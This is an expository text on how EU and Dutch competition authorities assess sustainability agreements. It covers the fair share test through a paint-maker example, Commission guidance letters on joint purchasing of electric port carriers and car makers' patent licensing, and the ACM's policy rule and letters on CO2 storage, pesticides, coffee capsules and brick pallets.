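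The Commission gives no percentage for a substantial overlap between the beneficiaries and the consumers harmed, but says that one is less likely when benefits are spread across a large section of society. This is hard to reconcile with its fuel example, in which drivers are part of a larger public that breathes the same air. The Belgian authority is clearer. Galli and Santoni report that it accepts that the overlap exists if the beneficiaries include all the consumers harmed, however many other people benefit.

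Even on the Belgian reading, the last requirement is still hard to meet when the benefits are global. The buyers of one product in one region receive only a small part of the total gain from a more stable climate. Austrian law avoids the problem by presuming that consumers receive a fair share of substantial ecological benefits, and the UK authority counts the benefits of climate agreements more widely.

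### An example with numbers

Suppose two million people each buy two tins of paint a year. The paint makers' agreement adds €1 to the price of every tin, so buyers lose €4 million a year, leaving aside those who stop buying paint. Eight million people live along the river, and a public study values the cleaner water at €1.50 a year for each of them. The total benefit to society is €12 million a year, three times what buyers lose.

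Only the buyers' share counts, however. Of the two million buyers, 1.6 million live along the river. The overlap is therefore substantial, and these buyers' share is 1.6 million × €1.50 = €2.4 million. As a group, buyers are still €1.6 million worse off, so the agreement fails the fair share condition. The table shows how the result changes if one fact is different:

| Situation | Buyers' loss | Benefits that count | Balance |
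|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | €4.0 million | €2.4 million | −€1.6 million |
| Cleaner water is worth €3 to each resident | €4.0 million | €4.8 million | +€0.8 million |
| Buyers would also pay €0.50 a tin to spare others the pollution | €4.0 million | €4.4 million | +€0.4 million |
| Only 100,000 buyers live along the river | €4.0 million | None, as the overlap is too small | −€4.0 million |

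The Commission looks at the overall effect on consumers in the market and does not require that each of them gain. If cleaner water is worth €3 to each resident, the paint makers' agreement passes even though 400,000 buyers live elsewhere and lose €2 a year each. If buyers would pay an extra €0.50 a tin, the paint makers have to make sure that this amount reflects only concern for other people and not the buyers' own cleaner water. Otherwise, they would count the same benefit twice.

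### Did the chapter change the law?

In its press release, the European Commission (2023) presented the revised guidelines as clearer and more up-to-date help for businesses that have to assess their own agreements. Colangelo (2024) concludes that the Commission "cautiously confirmed its traditional stance" while considering broader forms of benefit. Kloub and colleagues accept that guidelines cannot alter the framework of Article 101, but think the Commission stretched that framework in places, especially on treaties, restrictions by object and collective benefits.

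The Commission's 2023 guidelines are stricter on collective benefits than its 2001 guidelines, which complicates the claim that it has become more generous. The 2001 guidelines had a chapter on environmental agreements, in which the Commission accepted that benefits to society as a whole might outweigh harm to the buyers, as Galli and Santoni point out. The next version had no such chapter. The 2023 guidelines cover social goals as well as environmental ones, but require a substantial overlap between buyers and beneficiaries. They are still more generous on collective benefits than a test limited to the market itself.

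Critics disagreed about whether the Commission had gone too far or not far enough. CDC Cartel Damage Claims, a company that pursues damages claims against cartels, warned in its *Contribution to the public consultation of the draft revised Horizontal Cooperation Guidelines* (2022) that lenient treatment of sustainability agreements would make the law harder for both private claimants and authorities to enforce. In a PYMNTS column (2023), a Brussels competition lawyer complained of mixed signals and reported that some companies had publicly said the guidelines discouraged them from any sustainability cooperation with competitors.

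The chapter restates the central requirement that buyers receive full compensation, and the ACM's calculation for chicken would fail under Chapter 9 on the same figures. It changes more in practice for agreements that never need an exemption, because firms now have explicit conditions for sustainability standards and an explicit exclusion for agreements to comply with international treaties. The Commission first applied the chapter to a specific agreement in July 2025, in a guidance letter on electric port equipment.

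### What guidelines are worth in court

Guidelines are soft law, meaning that an authority publishes them to explain how it will act without making legislation. They bind the authority that issued them, because firms may legitimately expect it to follow its own text, but not courts or other authorities, as Galli and Santoni explain. The Commission acknowledges that the Court of Justice may interpret Article 101 differently.

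In *Expedia* (2012), a French court asked the European Court of Justice whether a national authority could act against an agreement between firms whose market share was below the threshold in the Commission's notice on minor agreements. The Court ruled that EU law did not prevent this. According to a commentary from Competition Policy International, it reasoned that the Commission had described the notice as not binding on national authorities and courts, and that those authorities had not declared that they would follow it. The Court also pointed out that the Commission had published the notice in the C series of the EU's Official Journal, which does not contain binding law. The 2023 guidelines appeared in the same series.

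A standard that meets all six conditions of the soft safe harbour is therefore fairly secure against action by the Commission, but a national authority could still investigate it, and a customer who had paid a higher price could sue for damages in a national court. The judge might find the Commission's reasoning persuasive but would have to decide the case under Article 101 itself.

Judges may also be less receptive to sustainability arguments than the Commission. Galli and Santoni cite a review by Marios Iacovides and Konstantinos Stylianou of 4,048 EU court decisions, Commission decisions, speeches and other documents from 1960 to 2022. The Commission endorsed sustainability as a goal of competition law in 83% of its decisions where the subject came up, compared with 29% for the EU courts.

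The courts could also go further than the Commission. In May 2025 Advocate General Emiliou, who advised the Court of Justice on the FIFA case, argued that non-economic benefits can count towards an exemption if they have tangible positive effects on the market or a closely connected one. Emiliou also suggested that "consumers" might include anyone exposed to the economic activity. That could include everyone who lives along the paint makers' river, not only people who buy paint. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, so firms can rely on Emiliou's reading only as far as the judgment of 16 July 2026 supports it (Court of Justice, 2026).

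## The European Commission's guidance letter on electric port equipment

On 9 July 2025 the European Commission told a group of port operators that they could buy electric container-handling machines together if they observed certain limits. It gave this view in one of its first two guidance letters under the Informal Guidance Notice of October 2022.

### Who may ask, and about what

Under the European Commission's notice, only firms and associations of firms can request a guidance letter on an agreement they have made or intend to make. Customers, campaigners and governments that want an agreement cleared therefore have to persuade the firms to apply. The firms can apply after they have started carrying out the agreement, but the Commission will not examine one that they have abandoned.

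The Commission takes a preliminary look at the facts and the law, and considers writing a letter only if the request meets two requirements:

- The question must be novel or unresolved. This means that EU case law and the Commission's published guidance, decisions and earlier letters do not answer it clearly enough.
- A public answer must add to legal certainty. The Commission looks at how important the products are to the economy and to consumers, whether the agreement's aims match its own priorities or the EU's interest, how much money the firms are investing, and how common such agreements are or could become. It may rely on just one of these factors.

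The factor about priorities helps climate projects as long as the Commission wants to cut emissions. A later Commission could use the same factor to favour different kinds of agreements.

Even if a request meets both requirements, the Commission answers only if doing so fits its enforcement priorities. It normally declines if a similar question is pending before the Court of Justice, or if a court or competition authority already has a case open on the agreement. Firms therefore usually cannot get guidance once they have been sued over the agreement.

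### What firms have to submit

Applicants do much of the legal work themselves. Their request must include:

- the names of all the firms concerned and the specific questions they want answered
- full information on every relevant point, with supporting documents
- their own preliminary view of why the question is novel, why a public answer would be useful, and how Article 101 applies
- a declaration that, to the best of their knowledge, no court or competition authority has a case pending on the agreement
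- a clear indication of any business secrets

Firms can first discuss a planned request with Commission officials informally and in confidence. Once they have applied, the Commission relies mainly on the information they have provided. It can also use public sources, ask the applicants for more information and, in exceptional cases, question other parties. It may share the request with national competition authorities and discuss the answer with them. The notice sets no deadline, but the Commission undertakes to try to tell applicants within a reasonable time what it intends to do.

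Firms can withdraw a request for guidance at any time, but the Commission keeps the information and can use it to open an investigation. *Guidance in Uncharted Territory*, by the law firm Steptoe, recommends approaching the Commission informally in some cases.

### How far firms can rely on a letter

In a guidance letter, the Commission summarises the facts and gives its main legal reasoning. It may choose to answer only some of the questions, set an expiry date, or make its view depend on particular facts. It then publishes a version agreed with the applicants that leaves out their business secrets.

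The Commission promises not to fine applicants who rely on a guidance letter in good faith, but they lose this protection if the information they gave was materially wrong or the facts have since materially changed. The Commission can also re-examine the agreement after a complaint, a new court judgment, or a change in the market or in its own policy. It must take its earlier letter into account, but it can investigate the agreement and impose fines without first revoking the letter, so firms whose circumstances have changed cannot assume that an unrevoked letter still protects them.

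National authorities and courts are free to disagree with a letter, but a national authority is less likely to do so if the Commission has consulted it beforehand. Consultation gives no such reassurance about how a court would rule if a supplier or customer sued.

### Why ports still use diesel carriers

Straddle carriers and shuttle carriers are tall wheeled machines that drive over a shipping container, lift it and carry it across the terminal. Most in European ports run on diesel. In a statement reproduced in CDE Almería's *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions* (2025), the Commission said this is because battery-electric carriers cost significantly more and because equipment from different suppliers, especially for charging, does not work together. An operator that installs one supplier's chargers may have to keep buying that supplier's carriers.

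APM Terminals, a terminal operator owned by the shipping group Maersk, wanted to work with other operators on both problems and asked the Commission about the plan in December 2024. The operators would pool part of their future demand for electric carriers, which should lower the price they pay and let suppliers predict sales. They would also agree on minimum technical specifications, mainly to make different suppliers' charging equipment compatible.

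The plan was much easier to defend than the Dutch chicken agreement because the port operators wanted to make the cleaner product cheaper, and each could still buy other carriers.

### Where joint buying can harm competition

Competitors that buy together can harm competition in two markets. In the market where they buy, they may have enough power to force suppliers to accept prices so low that the suppliers invest less or leave the market. In the market where they sell, they may coordinate more easily because they share more costs and know more about each other's plans. According to the Commission's 2023 guidelines, market power is unlikely if the buyers together hold no more than 15% of each market. Larger groups can still be lawful but need a more detailed assessment.

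The port operators buy carriers from equipment makers and sell terminal services to shipping lines. The Commission takes competition between terminals seriously. In December 2025 it opened an in-depth investigation into the purchase of a Barcelona container terminal by two companies, including the shipping group MSC, because it feared that shipping lines would face higher prices or worse service (European Commission, *Commission Staff Working Document accompanying the Report on Competition Policy 2025*, 2026).

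Genuine joint purchasing also differs from a buyer cartel, whose members, De Brauw explains, negotiate with the supplier separately while secretly coordinating what they will offer or accept. In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 car manufacturers and their trade association about €458 million over the recycling of old cars. The manufacturers had agreed not to pay the firms that dismantle the cars. They had also agreed not to promote information about recycling, so that consumers would put less pressure on them to do more than the law required. The port operators, by contrast, planned to approach suppliers openly as a group.

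### The safeguards

The Commission made its favourable view conditional on safeguards, such as freedom to buy alone, a cap on pooled demand, and limits on information exchange. Participation in the plan was also open and voluntary, according to Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* (2025).

Participation is voluntary and open to other terminal operators. If a few large operators excluded others from the group, they could buy carriers at a lower price while smaller competitors paid the full price.

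Each participant can still buy carriers independently. A supplier that loses the joint order can therefore still sell to the same operators, and an operator can buy elsewhere if it finds a better machine or a better price.

The operators may pool only a limited volume of their demand, so that they do not gain too much power over suppliers. Suppose European terminals buy 200 carriers a year and the participants buy 90 of them. If the participants pooled all 90, a supplier that lost the joint order would lose almost half the market. With a cap of 30, it could still compete for 170 carriers, including 60 that the participants buy on their own. Because the cap applies only to the pooled volume, even a group of large operators can stay below it.

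**Limits on information exchange.** Participants may share competitively sensitive information only as far as the agreement strictly requires. They need to know how many carriers the group will order, but not which terminals a competitor plans to expand or what it charges shipping lines. An operator's order can itself reveal its plans, since an operator that orders 40 new carriers for a terminal probably expects more traffic there. The operators could reduce this risk by having an outside agent collect the orders and disclose only the total.

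The Commission named no separate safeguard for the technical specifications in its public statement. The specifications are a standard, so the operators can also check them against the soft safe harbour. The main danger would be a specification that only one supplier could meet, because that supplier could then charge more, which would defeat the purpose of buying together.

### A clearance without an exemption

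The Commission concluded that the agreement, with the safeguards, did not raise concerns under Article 101. It seems to have found no appreciable restriction of competition, so the operators did not need to justify one. This reading fits the public statement, which mentions neither the exemption nor any of its four conditions, and the safeguards, which are meant to prevent harm to competition in the first place.

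This limits how much other firms can learn from the case. Lower emissions gave the Commission a good reason to answer, but they do not seem to have decided the outcome. The legal assessment might well have been the same if competitors had bought ordinary diesel carriers under the same safeguards, though the Commission probably would not have issued a guidance letter. It did not have to decide the value of cleaner air, or whether the people who benefit from it are also the terminals' customers. Firms whose agreement would raise prices, like the paint makers in the earlier example, still have no letter showing how the Commission would weigh collective benefits against that harm.

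The operators also did not have to prove how much faster ports would switch to electric equipment, which could have been difficult. APM Terminals has published forecasts by the Zero Emission Port Alliance, an industry group whose terminal operators represent 15% of the total market. Their purchasing plans suggest that, for most types of container-handling equipment, the battery-electric share of purchases will rise from 76% in the period starting in 2025 to more than 94% between 2031 and 2035. These are expectations rather than orders, and they cover more than straddle carriers. They may also assume that prices will fall, which is the aim of joint purchasing. But if operators would buy mostly electric machines anyway, a joint purchasing agreement only brings forward part of the reduction in emissions, and the firms could have counted only that part under the exemption.

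The case may not have raised a novel question. Joint purchasing is common, and the Commission's guidelines have a chapter on it. The Commission could have referred APM Terminals to that chapter and the one on sustainability. By answering, it showed that it may treat a familiar kind of agreement as novel when firms use it for a new purpose. Industrial News' *European Commission issues guidance on joint purchasing and technical specifications* quotes Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, on the policy reason. She said companies' efforts to decarbonise "should not be hampered by uncertainty about the application of our competition rules".

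APM Terminals waited about seven months for the letter. The Commission released the public version on 3 September 2025, according to MLex's *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025). The guidance applies for five years and only in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Ports use the equipment for much longer than five years, but this period includes the time when the first joint orders would do most to lower prices.

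The protection from fines may not cover every participant equally. In the notice, the Commission promises this protection to applicants, and it named only APM Terminals as an applicant. The Commission would find it hard to justify fining the other operators for an agreement it had told APM Terminals was acceptable, but it is safer for all participants to sign the request.

The territorial limit matters for companies that buy equipment worldwide, because authorities elsewhere can view joint purchasing decisions differently. De Brauw gives the example of soybean traders in Brazil who had agreed not to buy soy from parts of the Amazon deforested after 2008. In August 2025 the Brazilian competition authority opened a cartel investigation and then suspended the agreement, although some government ministries and agencies had signed it.

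### The letter on car makers' patent licences

On the same day, the Commission issued a guidance letter on the Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group, which BMW, Mercedes, Volkswagen and the industrial company thyssenkrupp planned to set up. The group would negotiate licences for standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a manufacturer has to use to comply with a technical standard such as 5G or wifi. A car that connects to a mobile network needs licences for many of these patents.

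The question was more clearly novel than the one about ports. The group resembles a joint purchasing arrangement, but its members would negotiate for the right to use inventions and would not buy goods or services. The European Commission saw no concerns under Article 101 as long as the group met four criteria:

1. It negotiates only over standards that are not specific to the car industry.
2. Its members together account for no more than 15% of total demand for licences to the patents concerned.
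3. Other companies in the sector can join, and negotiations are voluntary.
4. Members exchange only the information that is objectively necessary, and no commercially sensitive information.

The criterion about standards makes it easier to stay below 15%. Makers of phones, computers and many other devices also need wifi licences, so car makers are only a small part of demand. If only cars used the technology, the same companies could have great power over the patent holder. Patent holders do not have to negotiate with the group and can withdraw at any time (Arnold & Porter, 2025). They can then negotiate with each car maker separately.

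Sustainability plays only a small part in this case. The argument is that easier licensing promotes digital technology in cars, which can save energy and so help meet the EU's climate goals, but diesel cars need 5G licences as much as electric cars do. The letter is more useful as evidence of how the Commission treats groups of buyers. In both letters, it allowed competitors to negotiate together but limited how much of the market the group could represent.

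### The opinion on French wine

In 2025 the Commission also approved an agreement on prices, though the port operators could not have obtained approval for one. In the Occitanie region of southern France, producers of organic wine and of wine with the French environmental label Haute Valeur Environnementale earned less than conventional producers. There was too much wine on the market, consumers were watching prices more closely because of inflation, and few of them knew what sustainable production costs. Some producers might have returned to conventional methods or stopped making wine.

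The producers and their buyers therefore wanted to set indicative prices for wine sold in bulk. According to De Brauw, the parties calculate the cost of production for each of the two labels and for six grape varieties, then add a profit margin of up to 20%. They recalculate the prices every year, and the arrangement lasts two years.

Under the ordinary rules, competitors that agree on such prices would probably restrict competition by object. But EU competition law applies to farming only as far as the EU legislator decides. Article 210a of the regulation on agricultural markets exempts agreements that apply a sustainability standard higher than the law requires, provided that at least one party is an agricultural producer and the restrictions are indispensable to meeting the standard. Firms that meet these conditions may raise prices or reduce quantities without showing that consumers receive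 enough in return, the condition on which the chicken agreement failed.

The procedure is also more formal. Producers can request an opinion on whether their agreement complies with Article 210a, and the Commission must give one within four months.

| | Port equipment | Car makers' patent licences | Occitanie wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applied | Article 101 | Article 101 | Article 210a of the agricultural regulation |
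| What the firms do together | Buy electric carriers and set minimum specifications | Negotiate licences | Set indicative prices |
| Main limit | Cap on pooled volume | 15% of demand for the licences | Production costs plus up to 20% |
| Must the Commission answer? | No | No | Yes, within four months |

Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* treats the agricultural opinion as practical guidance on how the Commission will assess such agreements under Article 101, and as a sign of more flexibility towards environmental benefits. That seems to overstate what the opinion shows. The Commission may have commented on benefits to consumers, but the wine agreement was lawful because the legislator had created a special rule for it, which a paint maker or a port operator cannot use.

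EU lawmakers may widen the agricultural exception further. In December 2024 the Commission proposed extending Article 210a to certain social and economic aims. The Council and the European Parliament have also agreed on a separate exclusion for indicative wine prices set by organisations that represent the whole supply chain. Once it applies, the wine producers it covers will have less reason to ask for an opinion.

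### Letters since July 2025

The letters to the port operators and the car makers were the only ones the Commission issued in 2025, and no third letter seems to have followed in 2026. The next request could well come from companies that use critical raw materials, such as the metals in batteries. In April 2025 the Commission began asking these companies how competition law affects joint procurement, recycling and reuse, and it held a workshop with them that December. A&L Goodbody's *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition Law* (2025) also suggests that defence and AI firms might ask for similar guidance. The port letter would help such firms most with joint purchasing, because they could copy its safeguards, and much less with agreements not to sell certain products.

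## The Dutch policy rule and the letters issued under it

Neither of the Commission's two letters dealt with an agreement that makes buyers pay for a benefit to everyone. The ACM had worked out a test for such agreements in its draft guidelines of 2020 and 2021. When the Commission took a stricter view in 2023, the ACM stopped presenting the test as a reading of the law, but kept much of it as a policy for deciding which agreements to leave alone.

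### Benefits to society in the drafts

The ACM published the second draft of its *Guidelines Sustainability agreements* in January 2021. It singled out environmental-damage agreements, which reduce environmental harm not reflected in a product's price, such as greenhouse gas emissions, air pollution or wasted raw materials. Buyers would not have to be fully compensated if such an agreement also efficiently helped to meet a concrete policy goal, or a national or international standard that did not already bind the firms. The ACM's example of a policy goal was a government plan to cut carbon dioxide emissions in the Netherlands by a given percentage by a given year.

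The ACM thought this could be fair because buyers' demand for the product creates the problem society has to solve. Buyers also enjoy the cleaner environment as much as everyone else.

In the draft's main example, five producers of a semi-finished product, all outside the EU's emissions trading system, agree to make their production carbon-neutral within five years. The agreement raises their prices by 7%. The ACM values the avoided emissions at what it would cost to prevent them under national climate policy, and finds that the benefits offset the price increase over ten years. But only 30% of the Dutch population buys the end product, and the benefits to those people alone are too small to compensate them. The agreement would therefore fail a strict fair share test, but it passes under the draft because the benefits to the whole of Dutch society count.

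The paint makers from the earlier example would also have passed, as long as cleaner river water was a concrete policy goal, because the total benefit of €12 million a year exceeds the buyers' loss of €4 million.

Firms with a combined market share of up to 30% would not have needed such a calculation. The ACM would have accepted a description of the benefits, on the assumption that competition from the rest of the market would force the firms to pass on a fair share.

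Don, the ACM board member, objected to letting producers choose a public interest at their customers' expense. The requirement of a policy goal partly addresses this objection. Firms that aimed higher than the government's goal would have had to compensate buyers in full. The agreement also could not cost buyers more than any upcoming government measure with a similar aim.

The drafts would not have allowed the chicken agreement. In another example, slaughterhouses with 80% of Dutch pork sales agree to sell only meat from pigs kept in better conditions. The price of pork rises by 10% at first and is still almost 5% higher after ten years, but consumers are willing to pay only 3% extra, so the agreement fails. The ACM reasoned that poor animal welfare does not waste a shared natural resource in the way that pollution does. This distinction is debatable, since an animal's suffering is also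 a harm that the price of meat does not reflect.

### Why the ACM replaced the drafts

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Sustainability and Competition*, the ACM wrote its drafts mostly to steer the Commission towards a more lenient reading of Article 101. This worked only in part. The Commission's June 2023 guidelines included collective benefits but still required full compensation for buyers. The ACM said in *European Commission publishes new guidelines on competition and sustainability* (2023) that its own draft already offered firms more opportunities.

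The Commission's guidelines do not bind national authorities, so the ACM could in theory have kept its test. But many Dutch agreements affect trade with other member states, so they fall under Article 101 as well as Dutch law. Snoep, the ACM's chairman, gave this reason for following the Commission in the ACM's *Businesses can collaborate in order to achieve sustainability goals*. If the ACM had kept the drafts, it would have told firms that their agreements were lawful under EU law based on an interpretation the Commission had just rejected.

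The ACM's policy rule of 4 October 2023 is less than half as long as the drafts. It follows the Commission's guidelines, with two additions.

### The two situations in which the ACM will not act

Competitors may agree to comply with a binding national or European sustainability rule that the authorities do not or cannot fully implement or enforce. The Commission has a similar exclusion, but only for international treaties.

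The addition matters because an agreement to obey national law has little chance of an exemption, since the Commission does not accept that firms need a restrictive agreement to meet a legal duty. Without the addition, an agreement to obey national law would have to avoid appreciably restricting competition.

**Environmental damage.** Competitors may also agree to pursue a specific national or international policy goal for preventing environmental damage, even if buyers do not receive full compensation. The ACM will not continue its investigation if a first look makes it plausible that the agreement meets these conditions:

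- The agreement is necessary for the environmental benefits.
- The benefits sufficiently outweigh the possible harm to competition.
- Consumers of the product belong to the group that benefits, and receive an appreciable and objective part of the benefits.
- Enough competition remains.

The third condition is weaker than full compensation, but it still excludes some agreements. In the original paint example, buyers get back €2.4 million of the €4 million they lose, which is probably an appreciable part. If only 100,000 of them lived along the river, they would get back €150,000, and the ACM would probably look further.

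| | Commission guidelines, 2023 | ACM second draft, 2021 | ACM policy rule, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits that count | Those that reach buyers | Those to society | Those to society |
| What buyers must receive | Full compensation | The same benefits as everyone else | An appreciable and objective part of the benefits |
| If the agreement meets the conditions | It is exempt | It is exempt, in the ACM's view | The ACM does not investigate further |
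| Original paint example | Fails | Passes | The ACM probably leaves it alone |

### Enforcement priorities as a legal technique

Dutch administrative law allows the ACM to adopt policy rules, in which it explains how it will use its powers, for instance when it will impose a fine. The ACM distinguishes these from guidance documents, in which it explains how it interprets a statute.

The drafts were interpretive guidance. In the carbon-neutral example, the ACM concluded that the agreement met the fair share condition. Under the policy rule, it takes a first look and, if it finds the agreement plausible, spends its time on other cases without reaching such a conclusion. Macfarlanes' *Going Dutch on sustainability* points out that the ACM applies the Commission's guidelines if it does investigate fully. The ACM can therefore be more lenient than the Commission without contradicting it on the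 law.

The firms carry the remaining risk. Even if the ACM takes no action against the paint makers, a chain of hardware shops could sue them for the extra euro per tin. The judge would have to decide whether the agreement satisfies Article 101, regardless of the ACM's priorities. If the judge follows the Commission's guidelines, the agreement breaches Article 101 and is void, and the shops can claim damages.

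The Commission can still investigate cross-border agreements. Macfarlanes suggests that this could be more likely where the ACM holds back from acting against an agreement that the Commission considers unlawful. The Commission would probably investigate only large firms, but they are the most likely to have such agreements.

When the ACM concludes that an agreement does not restrict competition, it takes a view on the law that a court or another authority looking at the same facts might well share. Firms are therefore safer with a letter stating that conclusion than with one in which the ACM only declines to act.

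### How firms obtain the ACM's view

Firms first assess their own agreement, then contact the ACM, preferably early, and send it their assessment. The ACM relies on what the firms submit and on public information, and does no investigation of its own. It asks questions where something is unclear and publishes the result without business secrets.

The process can take as long as it did for the port operators in Brussels. An association of coffee companies applied on 4 December 2023, discussed its plan with the ACM a week later, sent more information in April and June, and received its letter on 4 July 2024. Some other applicants have waited less than three months, and some more than eight.

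The ACM accepts a wider range of requests than the Commission. It does not seem to require a novel question, and several of its letters concern ordinary cooperation. When the Commission was planning its own notice on informal guidance, the ACM asked for less rigid conditions. Applicants also don't have to be firms. The Social and Economic Council, which advises the Dutch government, made two of the requests because it hosts the secretariats of the agreements concerned. But the agreement must concern sustainability. Firms with other kinds of agreement ordinarily have to judge for themselves, according to *Shell-Total CO2 storage plan fleshes out European antitrust debate on sustainability* (Hirst, 2022).

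In its letters, the ACM typically writes that it will not investigate further "at the moment". It can reopen the matter, for instance after a complaint, and may then find that the agreement breaks the law. It will not impose a fine in that case if the applicant informed it in good faith and the participants help to make the agreement comply with the law. An association or secretariat can apply on behalf of all participants. This avoids the doubt about who was protected in the port case, where APM Terminals was the only named applicant. The ACM adds that this policy is its own choice and does not bind other authorities.

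The ACM went further in its 2021 draft, promising not to fine firms that had published their agreement and followed the draft in good faith, even if they had never asked for the ACM's view.

### Carbon storage in the North Sea

The boldest agreement the ACM has cleared dates from the time of the drafts. Shell and TotalEnergies wanted to store carbon dioxide in their empty gas fields under the North Sea. This was part of Aramis, a project with two state-owned companies to build a terminal, a compressor and a large pipeline for several billion euros.

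To reduce their risk, Shell and TotalEnergies planned to sell the first 5 million tonnes of annual CO2 storage capacity, about a fifth of the total, together at joint prices and under 15-year contracts. They would compete to sell the rest. The ACM allowed this in June 2022, as it announced in *Shell and TotalEnergies can collaborate in the storage of CO2*.

Competitors who set prices together usually commit a serious breach of competition law, and the ACM could not rule out that the plan would appreciably restrict competition. It nevertheless found that the plan met the ordinary conditions for an exemption. Working together would let the companies avoid building infrastructure twice, gain economies of scale, and create a new market. The project could not go ahead without the joint sales, and the industrial customers would be better off.

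The ACM added that the plan would probably also have passed as an environmental-damage agreement. Hirst reports that it wrote that, on a rough estimate, the benefits to consumers and society would probably outweigh the harm "even if the emitters would have been worse off". The outcome did not depend on this second ground, so this reasoning is weak evidence of what the ACM would have done with an agreement that did leave customers worse off.

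The second ground is also hard to reconcile with the coal plants case. Because of the EU's emissions trading system, the ACM gave almost no weight in that case to lower carbon dioxide emissions. The customers for carbon storage could buy allowances under the same system, and without a government subsidy, storage would cost them more than allowances. The explanation may be that the drafts tied the benefit to a national goal. Storing carbon dioxide helps the Netherlands reach its own target even if a factory elsewhere in Europe then emits more, though it may then do less for the climate.

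More than 20 potential customers came forward for the joint offer, and together they wanted more than the 5 million tonnes available, according to Aramis (2023). But a clearance could not make the rest of the project profitable. Offshore Engineer's *Netherlands Commits $726M for Aramis CCS as Shell, TotalEnergies Opt Out* reports that the state later took over a large part of the risk. Shell and TotalEnergies opted out, though they still intended to develop the storage sites and sell storage and transport.

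### Garden centres and supermarkets

The ACM issued its letter on garden centres in September 2022 and published a study of the letter's effects in February 2025. Some growers of ornamental plants use illegal pesticides, which can make plants grow better and die less often. Hundreds of members of the Dutch garden retail association agreed to have plants tested at random in accredited laboratories. If a test finds an illegal substance, the garden centre refuses the plants and informs the others. The grower can resume supply after declaring in writing that it no longer uses the substance, showing what it has changed, and passing another test.

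Competitors who jointly exclude a supplier usually break the law, as Snoep acknowledged when the ACM announced its decision. But competition rules do not exist to protect competition by illegal means. The ACM concluded that the agreement was not anticompetitive, as long as it remained open and transparent and the garden centres took great care before excluding anyone. In its *Letter in response to sustainability initiative about reduction of illegal pesticides*, the ACM explained that it therefore did not consider whether the agreement qualified for an exemption.

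The ACM's later study, *Impact assessment of sustainability initiative in garden retail sector*, is one of the few attempts to find out what a cleared agreement achieved. Garden centres or their association had confronted growers about suspected illegal pesticides six times since 2022, but the ACM could not establish whether growers used less of them as a result. It found no sign of higher plant prices, and some garden centres had gone beyond the agreement. The ACM saw the six cases as a sign that the agreement had a positive effect on competition. That seems generous, since the cases show that garden centres use the procedure but are little evidence of how many growers still use illegal pesticides.

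The ACM's clearest refusal concerned supermarkets. From 1 July 2023 Dutch shops had to charge customers separately for disposable plastic cups and food containers, and the supermarkets' trade association wanted its members to agree on a fixed surcharge. The ACM rejected this in *no need for collective price-fixing agreements among supermarkets about plastic packaging*, because fixing the price did not seem necessary for sustainability. The law already required a charge, and each chain could set the amount itself. In its 2021 draft, the ACM had likewise rejected a fixed surcharge in a hypothetical agreement between wood processors but accepted most of the rest of the agreement.

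### Commercial waste

The ACM first applied the policy rule on the day it adopted it. Competing waste collectors wanted to offer new business customers only contracts for at least two separate waste streams, such as paper and residual waste. This would apply to customers with at least 240 litres of waste a week. Almost all businesses must already separate their waste by law, but a collector that insists on it may lose customers to one that does not.

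The ACM treated the waste collectors' initiative as an agreement to comply with a binding rule, the first of the two situations in its policy rule. A few customers have no legal duty to separate waste and would lose the choice not to. In its *Letter in response to sustainability initiative of waste collectors stimulating recycling*, the ACM considered this group so small that the effect on the Dutch market would be negligible.

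### Coffee capsules

The coffee companies' plan involved Nespresso, Jacobs Douwe Egberts and seven other producers, which together make about 90% of the coffee capsules on the Dutch market. Recyclers recovered an estimated 25% of aluminium capsules and 5% of plastic ones, and the rest mostly went to incinerators. The producers proposed to help pay for machines that pick capsules out of household waste.

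Recycling aluminium capsules is an unusually clear case of free-riding. A sorting machine can recognise aluminium but not a brand, so a producer that paid for a machine on its own would also be recycling its competitors' capsules. Waste companies had little reason to buy the machines themselves, since capsules make up less than 1% of the waste.

In its *Informal guidance regarding the ‘recycling of coffee capsules’ initiative* (2024), the ACM found it plausible that the plan did not restrict competition. Any producer could join. The cost was a tiny fraction of the retail price, and each producer would decide for itself whether to pass it on. The contributions depended on market shares, which competitors should not learn from each other, so an outside service provider would calculate the amounts and the board would not see them.

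The ACM worried more about innovation, because producers that have paid for machines to sort aluminium and plastic may lose interest in compostable capsules. The association replied that its members remained free to use other materials and that several already sold compostable capsules. The ACM accepted this but told the association to make sure recycling did not crowd out other investments, and said it might ask for information later.

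### Natural stone and metals

Two letters concern responsible business conduct abroad, such as preventing child labour in quarries or pollution from metal production. The first, *Informal guidance TruStone Initiative* (2025), covers an agreement between Dutch and Flemish natural stone companies, trade unions, civil society organisations and public buyers. Each importer has to investigate the risks in its supply chain within a year of joining, and draw up its own plan for dealing with them.

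The ACM saw no risk of an appreciable restriction of competition. Participation was voluntary and open, companies could do more than the agreement required, and they had not agreed on passing on costs. The ACM paid most attention to how information is shared. The secretariat removes sensitive details from the companies' plans before publishing them. It also publishes a list of the districts where participants buy stone, so that quarry workers can file complaints and campaigners can do research. The list does not show which importer buys where. Civil society organisations, but not competitors, can see which company buys from which supplier.

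Companies may also work together on living wages. They can jointly estimate the living wage in a region, but they do not exchange information about wages or prices, and each talks to its own suppliers. If they later want to pressure a supplier jointly, they have to assess that plan separately where necessary.

The metals agreement works much the same way, and the ACM cleared it on the same ground in *Informal guidance Sectoral agreement Metals sector* (2025). The ACM also warned about joint training on new EU rules for sustainability reporting and supply chains. Competitors who discuss what a vague rule requires could settle on the least demanding interpretation, so the ACM told them to rely on objective sources. It had made the same point to banks that wanted to cooperate on sustainability reports.

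### Brick pallets and the other letters of 2026

In January 2026 the ACM cleared a deposit scheme for brick pallets. Manufacturers mostly deliver bricks on single-use wooden pallets. Under the scheme, 11 Dutch manufacturers would set up a non-profit cooperative to buy recycled-plastic pallets, which should last ten years, and lend them out for a deposit. Ashurst's *Environmental Joint Purchasing* (2026) explains that manufacturers could still use other pallets and did not have to take a minimum number. The pallet itself made up less than 5% of the cost of a loaded pallet, so sharing pallets would not make the manufacturers' total costs much more alike. The ACM found no appreciable restriction of competition, provided the scheme did not discourage further investment in greener pallets.

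The safeguards resemble those in the Commission's letter on port equipment. However, the ACM did not need a cap on joint purchases, because brick makers buy too small a share of all pallets to have much power over the suppliers.

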